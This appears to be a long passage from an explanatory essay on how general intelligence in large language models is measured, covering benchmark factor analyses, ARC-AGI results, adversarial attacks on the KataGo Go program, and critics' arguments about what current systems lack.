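*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) accounts for model size in an analysis of results from a public leaderboard of open models. Ordinary factor analysis treats the scores as the product of hidden abilities alone. In Kearns's statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, which then produce the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model fitted the data better, even after adjusting for its complexity. In Kearns's view, the dominant factor had mostly been a proxy for size.

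This result weakens the case for a single underlying ability, but it can't rule one out. If making a network larger gives it one general ability, that ability will track size closely, and controlling for size will remove its effect too. Correlations can't distinguish this from many separate skills that all improve with size. An experiment could, for instance by training models of the same size on different material and checking which skills vary together.

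The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain than the rise. He thinks the general factor weakened from 92% to 77% because companies stopped following the same recipe and began to specialise. But the average score also rose, from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks they have less room to differ, so chance accounts for more of the remaining difference, which could also weaken the factor. For models released after September 2024 he gives a figure of 64%, but it comes from only four models on four tests, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor.

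Krakauer also subtracted the general component. Seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he took this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees such a result. The five tests had almost equal weights, so each model's leftover scores must roughly cancel out, and a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on another. If the tests have similar amounts of variation left, their average correlation will be about −1/4 whether or not there is any trade-off. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, because they suggest some real grouping of skills below the general factor. Contest mathematics and graduate science still rose and fell together (0.59), and so did school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

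### Epoch's index and the Claude dimension

Many models have never taken the same tests, because benchmarks become too easy and researchers replace them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

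1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. For instance, on an invented benchmark with d = 140 and s = 0.1, a model at 130 would score 27%, a model at 150 would score 73% and a model at 170 would score 95%. The second gain of 20 is as large as the first on the index, but it adds only 22 percentage points to the score because the benchmark is running out of hard questions.

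The index's scale is arbitrary: Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at 167. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good at its own subject. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, including scores that developers raise by training for the test.

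The formula assumes a single dimension, so a high ECI can't be evidence that one exists. Epoch AI looked for that evidence separately and found that benchmarks typically rank models in similar orders, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. Agreement was nearly as high between subjects as within them. Epoch also cautions that benchmarks will agree more when they cover models released over many years. Almost any test will rank GPT-5 above GPT-2, but rankings of models released within a few months of each other can differ more.

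Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, much less than Krakauer's 90%, perhaps because these tests were more varied. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer over many steps but worse at video tasks and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

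Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, so finding a general factor does not refute the coverage objection, which in effect claims that we live in the contingent world. Epoch takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on software work and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

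### Scores by ability

A general factor compares models with each other, but researchers can also compare models with people by using psychologists' list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results, and scores each out of 10.

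| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The individual scores are more useful than the total, which makes GPT-5 look more than halfway to AGI. GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories. Its weights did not change after training, so it lost whatever it worked out in one conversation unless other software saved it. A person with full marks in mathematics who could not form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs.

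Adding up the scores hides this, because a high score in one ability can make up for a lack of another. Multiplying the ten scores would be no better, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero and look equally far from AGI. The right way to combine the scores depends on how far one ability can substitute for another in real work, and the theory doesn't settle that.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties, with no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the questions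 private, and have an independent party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles and publish no scores for real systems. They think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody can yet fill in a full profile. They also argue that a system well below people on one faculty would fail at some real tasks. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the link between faculties and practical work still needs evidence.

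The profile also sets a higher standard than it seems to, because most people would not score above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. They are not independent, so the real share is higher. A system could have every ability that people have, at a typical human level, and so still fall short of the standard.

Roitblat has a more basic objection to using human tests at all. Psychologists established what these tests measure by studying people, and their findings may not apply to a machine that learned differently. For example, vocabulary is a reasonable sign of intelligence in children who grew up speaking the language, because brighter children tend to pick up more words, but an LLM's designers decide its vocabulary in advance. Similarly, 20 hours of practice can raise a student's score on the SAT, an American college admission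 test, by 115 points, and LLMs have seen far more practice material than any student. Private questions help with memorised answers but don't solve this problem, since a system may have practised thousands of questions of the same type.

### Tasks that nobody has practised

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data, or by building the solution in. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from that experience. If two students reach the same standard in Hungarian, one after 100 lessons and the other after 1,000, the first learned more efficiently,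 unless she already spoke a related language such as Finnish.

Chollet also published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes or moving an object until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so learning one rule helps little with the next.

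| Test | Early LLM score | Later LLM score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Under 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

LLMs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved around a fifth of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, so some of the puzzles could be solved by brute force. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, one of the early models trained to reason at length, scored 76%, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98%, at a cost of about half a dollar per puzzle.

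The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests, designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force. Its puzzles often combine several rules, or make one rule depend on another. At least two people on a test panel solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best reasoning models of early 2025 scored only a few percent.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to learn by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that wins after many wasted actions doesn't get full marks. People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best system scored 0.50%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and on 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

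Both figures are for the same model on the same day, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. A long game produces more text than a model can consider at once, so parts of the record have to be summarised or dropped. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The 99.9% came from a harness that let Astra use context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

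The gap suggests that much of what Astra lost on the standard harness came from trouble handling a long record rather than from failing to understand the games. The higher figure, 99.9%, is the better measure of what OpenAI's product can do, but tracking whether models are improving requires a harness that stays the same. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator.

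The results from early 2026 and from September point in different directions for the tree-and-moon argument. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, models that had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 scored almost nothing on it, as a critic would have predicted. If their success on the grid puzzles had reflected a broad ability to handle new problems, some of that ability should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3's simple games, which people can solve. But critics who expected LLMs to stay near zero were wrong. Half a year later, a general-purpose model earned most of the possible score on these games, which test exploration and planning and have little to do with recalling text.

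It's harder to say how much of that gain reflects efficient learning in Chollet's sense. His definition compares skill with the experience behind it, but ARC-AGI scores measure only skill. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra practised on. The exact games in the test were new to it, but developers had six months to study ARC Prize's public sample games and build others like them. Each version of the test has lasted less time than the one before. That could mean models are getting more general, or that companies now prepare for new versions faster. The first score on a new kind of test is better evidence of generality than the best later score, because nobody has been able to prepare for it. On ARC-AGI-3, the first score was 0.50%.

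### Where strong systems break

Another way to check what a system has learned is to search for its failures, which a high average score can hide.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. The new program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet amateurs could easily beat it. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring. KataGo usually failed to react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

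Capturing stones by surrounding them is the basic idea of Go, and beginners learn it in their first lesson. KataGo had played millions of games against itself and could apply the idea in almost every position that came up in them, but it apparently hadn't learned it in a form that covered rings of stones. In a 2024 follow-up study, researchers tried to fix the flaw by training Go programs on such positions and by changing the type of network. These programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but newly trained attackers still beat them, mostly with variations on the ring.

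KataGo is a narrow system, so its failure isn't direct evidence about whether LLMs are general, but it shows how little we can infer from superhuman scores, even about the task itself. A human champion might also show some odd weaknesses if someone could play millions of games against a frozen copy of them. But a champion who lost a few games to the ring would start to watch for it. KataGo's weights don't change during play, so it would lose the same way again.

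More recent work finds a similar unevenness in LLMs. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the solver completes a pattern of shapes. In a memory test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. In a card-sorting test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

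The best models equalled or beat the small group of people who took the text versions of the three tests. The models did worse on all three when the tests were given as pictures. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, scoring about 81%, compared with 43 to 44% on a text version.

The box test is the most revealing because each prompt included the full history of the game, so the models didn't need to remember anything. People who also had the history scored 0.98 out of 1, but several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the description added no information. Some results were also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

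Misreading images is only part of the explanation. Weaker models often named boxes that didn't exist, which suggests they had misread the picture. Stronger models more often reopened boxes they had already found empty or that could no longer hold a token. On the card-sorting test, weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared the models with only 11 people, and with only 9 on the text puzzles. They also limited the models to 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn on the box and card tests, which may have held some of them back. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a system that can win medals in mathematics but reopens a box it has already found empty has a different mix of abilities from any healthy adult.

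The same study analysed the scores of 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks and found a single general factor. A strong general factor can coexist with the uneven results, and with large gaps between LLMs and people, because it describes only how models differ from one another. If every model is equally bad at something, or if no benchmark covers it, the analysis can't detect that weakness.

### Adaptability as the target

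All these methods use people as the standard of generality in some way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects that standard. One of its authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea that LLMs will lead to human-level AI.

They argue that people only seem general to themselves. Evolution equipped us for particular tasks, such as moving around, recognising objects and planning, and we don't notice the tasks we can't do, because we can't do them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. They say he is bad at chess compared with a computer, and we call him good only because other people are worse. No amount of practice would let him match a program that a competent engineer can now build without much difficulty.

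Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument on social media in December 2025, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible task. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems within their actual limits.

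The reply is correct, but it mostly doesn't affect what people ordinarily mean by AGI. The great majority of possible problems, such as memorising a random table of a trillion numbers, interest no one. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean that one person can learn to cook, argue a legal case and repair a bicycle. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others on average across all possible problems. But real-world problems share a good deal of structure, and the theorem doesn't prevent one method from doing well on most of them.

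Their practical argument for specialists is better. A system that has to do everything must divide its capacity among many tasks, and training on one task sometimes harms performance on another. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well partly because its developers designed it only for that. They argue that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different AIs. However, general models have overtaken specialists in some fields, as Gemini did at the Mathematical Olympiad, though with extra training for it.

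They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general or to use human performance as the benchmark.

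A system that met this standard could learn everything people can do, so it would satisfy the learning half of most definitions of AGI, with a higher standard of performance. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, but the proposal also changes what counts as progress. Learning an unfamiliar game in an afternoon would count for a lot, even if the system played badly at first. A high score on a fixed list of tasks would count for little, and a chess program that took years of engineering for one game would count for almost nothing, however well it played.

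Goldfeder and colleagues give no scores on this measure. Anyone producing them would have to choose which new skills to test, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. The tester would also have to know what each system had already practised, because a system that seems to learn a game in an afternoon may have trained on a thousand similar games.

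## What critics say current systems still lack

A low score shows that a system can't do something yet, but not that developers couldn't fix the problem with more of the same method. Critics who think current methods will fall well short of general AI therefore have to name something those methods can't supply. They most often name common sense, the ability to learn quickly and keep learning, a model of the physical world, reliable abstract reasoning, or a body. Most of these critics expect other methods to produce general AI, but a few think it is impossible.

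### Common sense

Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought common sense was the obstacle researchers kept running into. Mitchell uses the term to mean vast knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks machines would need infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people. They would also need to form abstract concepts and draw analogies with past experience.

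Her evidence is the kind of mistake neural networks make. A network may learn a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It might recognise cows by the grass behind them and then miss a cow on a beach.

LLMs have since weakened this argument, because much of the knowledge that experts never thought to put into expert systems is on the web. An LLM can explain why a car at the bottom of a lake won't start. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of common sense using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, and grammar alone doesn't explain the change. By 2019 language models trained on similar sentences were getting more than 90% right. Few researchers concluded that the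 models had common sense. If they were right, the test hadn't measured what its designers wanted.

LLMs are less reliable at using what they know. The models that reopened boxes they had just found empty could presumably have explained why that was pointless.

Mitchell notes that "common sense" has become an umbrella term for whatever AI systems lack. If the term is used that way, the claim that AI lacks common sense can never be proved wrong, because any remaining weakness counts as missing common sense. Critics could make the claim testable by agreeing in advance on a job, such as running a household's errands for a month, and on which mistakes no sensible adult would make. A system that made almost none of those mistakes would have the common sense that matters for general AI.

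### Learning quickly and continuing to learn

Ilya Sutskever helped build the 2012 image-recognition network, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. He thinks the basic problem is how models learn. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work.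 In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than current models do. He accepts that people need less practice at vision and movement because evolution gave them a head start, since our ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But none of those ancestors needed algebra or computer code, and people still learn these from far fewer examples than a model does. His conclusion is plausible, though evolution could also have supplied general skills that help with algebra, such as the capacity for abstraction that Ngo emphasised.

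Sutskever says he has ideas about what the better way is but can't discuss them publicly. He does discuss value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In most reinforcement learning on LLMs, a model may take thousands of steps before its answer is scored, and it learns nothing until then. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. So value functions can't be what current systems lack, and outsiders have no specific mechanism to check.

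Sutton gives more detail. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he objects that LLMs learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. The agent he has in mind has four parts:

- a policy, which chooses what to do;
- a value function, which estimates how well things are going;
- a perception component, which works out the current situation;
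- a transition model, which predicts what each action would lead to.

This agent learns continually by acting, comparing the result with its prediction and adjusting. Sutton uses the example of someone starting a company that may not pay off for ten years. Suppose the founder's value function estimates a 10% chance of success, which rises to 15% after the first big customer. The 5-point increase acts as an immediate reward for whatever won the customer. Sutton helped invent this method, called temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. Transformer notes that researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system works the same way.

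Sutton thinks no developer can train a system in advance on everything it will need to know, because the world is too big. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what a particular company's clients want and how that company works, and no training set contains that.

Patel replied that an LLM could be the starting point for such an agent. It already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward, and this kind of training had just produced gold-medal results in mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He also said that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about why. DeepSeek's results support Patel on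 problems whose answers can be checked, but they provide little evidence about other problems.

Patel also pointed out that LLMs adapt within a conversation, for example by dropping an approach that isn't working. This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't last, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

Sutton's claim that nothing in current training makes a network generalise well is weaker. He thinks researchers keep adjusting their systems until they find one that does. When Patel mentioned Olympiad problems, Sutton replied that if a problem has only one solution, finding it isn't generalisation. By that standard, hardly any result in mathematics could be evidence against his claim. The results of Huan and colleagues support him only in part, since imitation damaged some of the model's other skills but reinforcement learning improved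 them.

A long trial in a real job would test both men's claims. Developers could give a system several months of work whose details aren't in any training data, and compare it with a new employee. If the system learned from its mistakes as fast as the employee, kept its old skills and needed no retraining by engineers, the objection would fail, even if its weights never changed and it relied on good notes.

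### A model of the physical world

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build something other than LLMs. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, which predicts how the world will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. A Temple University summary of his 2022 proposal describes common sense as a collection of such models, which an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. Animals that have them can learn new skills in very few trials. If LeCun is right, the lack of a world model explains both why LLMs lack common sense and why they learn slowly.

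In a talk, LeCun (2022) laid out the six modules of his design. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. A cost module measures the system's "discomfort", and an actor looks for actions that will keep it low. Short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that errors can pass backward between modules, so developers could train the modules together.

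For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is nearly impossible and usually doesn't matter. A JEPA predicts a summary instead. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses one to plan for a robot, sets out the steps:

1. An encoder, E, turns the current observation, o, into a list of numbers called an embedding, E(o).
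2. A second encoder, g, puts the possible action, a, into a similar form, g(a).
3. A predictor, P, uses both to predict the embedding of the next observation.
4. During training, the program compares the prediction with the embedding of what happened next, E(o′), and adjusts all three networks to reduce the difference.
5. To plan, the system feeds each prediction back into P and so imagines several steps ahead. It compares the imagined results with the embedding of a goal and chooses the actions that come closest.

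Suppose the embedding of a cup on a table is (3, 1), and the predictor estimates that a push will change it to (4.5, 1). The robot pushes, and the encoder gives (5, 1) for the new scene. The squared error is 0.5², or 0.25.

This kind of training has an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder gives (0, 0) for every scene, the predictor can always predict (0, 0), and the error is zero although the system has learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to driving, calls this representation collapse. Developers prevent it by adding a second term to the loss:

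L = average of ‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

R penalises embeddings that are all alike, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Leaving out the pixels makes planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels. A robot using V-JEPA 2 could move objects it had never seen when told to. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a way to train a whole JEPA from raw pixels, and *H-JEPA* (2026) adds a hierarchy of world models. A hierarchy should help with longer plans because the system can choose the main steps before the details, as a person planning a trip abroad decides to go to the airport before planning each footstep.

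These results show that JEPAs can do some things LLMs do badly. But 16 seconds is slow for planning how to move a cup, and Transformer reports that planning with world models works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far. None of the results suggests that a JEPA could argue a legal case, so for now there is better evidence that JEPAs make good robot controllers than that they are a route to general AI.

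LLMs have also learned more about the physical world than LeCun expected. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could say that the object moves. Patel calls LLMs the best world models anyone has made. Sutton disagrees. He argues that people have a model of the world, and an LLM only predicts what they would say.

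The two sides could settle this by giving an LLM-based system and a JEPA the same small amount of practice with an unfamiliar machine, then asking each system to predict how its own actions will affect the machine. If the LLM-based system did as well as the JEPA, it would be hard to argue that LLMs can't learn a usable world model.

### Reliable abstract reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made much the same criticism of neural networks since 1998. One of his early examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, such as 1111, it produced 1110. The part of the network that produced the last digit had been trained only on cases where the correct output was 0. A person who saw the same examples would guess that the rule is to copy the input, and could apply it to any number.

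R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that Marcus made the same case at the Royal Society in London in October 2025. He said LLMs still often have trouble with material unlike what they were trained on. His examples included image systems that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three. He thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways, so he wants hybrid systems that also combine different kinds of parts.

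He also argued that scaling laws are only observations, like the old rule that chips keep getting denser, and can stop holding. He saw GPT-5 as a sign that this was happening, since OpenAI had promoted it for years and it turned out to be "just okay". His complaint about OpenAI's publicity was fair, but it was a poor predictor of later progress. Only 13 months later, GPT-6 Astra was 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

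Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agrees with Marcus that current models are "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and bad at some easy ones. He still thinks we are "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expects it within a couple of years, because new models keep succeeding where older ones failed. One of his engineers couldn't get a model to do difficult systems programming, but the next version could do it from a design document. This shows that particular failures can be temporary, but it doesn't answer Marcus, who expects new ones on tasks the training data doesn't cover.

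Chollet made a similar criticism in 2024. He described LLMs as stores of learned patterns that couldn't adapt to a new problem, and thought they were leading the field away from general AI. He had a test for this ability, ARC-AGI-1, which he had published in 2019, so it is hard to accuse him of choosing it to suit his conclusion. After OpenAI's o3 did well on the test in December 2024, he said the model could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He still denied that it was AGI, and the next year he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that solve a problem.

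It can be hard to tell whether a model doesn't know a rule or makes mistakes applying it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models solved small versions but failed completely on large ones. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, so a model that knew the rule but got each move right only 99.9% of the time would finish without an error in 36% of attempts. At 99.99%, it would succeed in 90%. Some models may also have run out of room to write down all the moves.

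A better test would let the model check its work as it goes, as a person with pencil and paper would. If the failures disappeared, the model had learned the rule but applied it unreliably. If it kept failing on longer or unfamiliar versions, Marcus's explanation would look much stronger. For many jobs, such as accounting, the difference hardly matters, because misapplying a known rule once in every thousand entries is still unacceptable.

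### A body

Mitchell thinks it may be a mistake to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. According to the theory of embodied cognition, even abstract thinking depends on the body's systems for perceiving, moving and feeling. She cites evidence that the brain structures we use for thinking are richly connected to those we use for sensing and moving. She also points out that ordinary language is full of bodily metaphors, such as grasping an idea or falling into debt. Most neural networks take in data passively and never act on the world through a body.

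Bakshi, a lawyer, makes the related demand that a system's words connect to the things they refer to, which philosophers call symbol grounding. An LLM connects words with other words, but perhaps not with things. Someone who tried to learn Hungarian from a dictionary written entirely in Hungarian would have the same problem. Bakshi adds that an agent whose words had no connection to the shared world couldn't be a witness or make a contract.

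This evidence is mostly about how people think, so it doesn't show that every intelligent system has to think that way. Bakshi acknowledges that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, but he tries to list just what any general intelligence would need. A body would belong on that list only if a system without one failed at something other than moving around.

Defenders of LLMs often cite Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind and learned about much of the world through language. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) adds that early doubters underestimated how well grounded LLMs would be. A program has never been in the sea, but it can draw on everything people have written about being in it. Keller is a weak example, though, because she managed without sight and hearing but still had a body and a sense of touch.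 In her own account, she understood what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

Many LLMs now train on images and sound as well as text, so they no longer connect words only with other words. But the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested did worse with pictures than with text, which suggests that the connection between the two is still poor.

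Researchers could test whether a body helps with thinking by training two models on the same text and giving one of them a robot to control as well. If controlling the robot made that model better at law or economics, embodied cognition would apply to machines too. If it improved only physical tasks, machines would need a body for housework but not for most intellectual work. Mitchell borrows from Marcus the example of charades, which requires both physical and social skill. A machine that could mime and guess with a group of strangers would need most of what these critics say is missing.

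### Critics who expect another route

Sutskever, Sutton, LeCun and Chollet all expect machines to become much more capable than LLMs. Sutskever thinks present methods will "go some distance and then peter out", but he expects that in 5 to 20 years a machine will learn as well as a person does. He treats people as proof that such learning is possible. These critics think LLMs have a low ceiling but don't think AI in general does, so they shouldn't be quoted as evidence that general AI is far away.

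Marcus said in 2025 that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules.

The critics agree more about LLMs than about what should replace them. Marcus wants developers to build in more structure, and LeCun's six modules are a step in that direction. Sutton wants them to build in less, and says that general methods such as search and learning have "totally won". Yet he wrote to Marcus to salute him for pointing out the limits of LLMs. This is not much of a reversal, though R&D World presents it as one. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay, already called for systems that discover things for themselves, and he told Patel that LLMs may turn out to be one more method that relied on human knowledge and lost.

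Marcus and Sutton probably cannot both be right about the remedy, so their agreement is some evidence that LLMs have a real weakness but gives little support to any particular alternative. Transformer describes the case against scaling as mostly a hunch, with little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### The argument that general AI is impossible

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the much stronger claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, however people build it. They first made this claim in a 2022 book.

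A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a natural and social environment. Some critics argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that nobody can write or train a model that behaves as people do, and that faster computers won't help.

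The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one member of a group over a long time matches the average over the whole group. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply your money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents.

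Machine learning lowers a network's average error on past examples, and its developers assume that future cases will come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing cases from a different distribution. Low error in training therefore does not guarantee good performance later.

This argument doesn't show that general AI is impossible. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a very short program can simulate it perfectly. The critics acknowledge that real complex systems are different, but then their argument has to rest on complexity, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that complexity is beyond every machine. Nor does the lack of a guarantee prove that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee that what they learned last year will work next year, and they usually manage.

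Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical objections. One relies on a theorem that a network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network could produce it. They answer that the theorem gives no method for finding the right weights and assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, whereas the world keeps changing. This is a good answer, because the theorem shows only that networks can be flexible enough to represent such a function.

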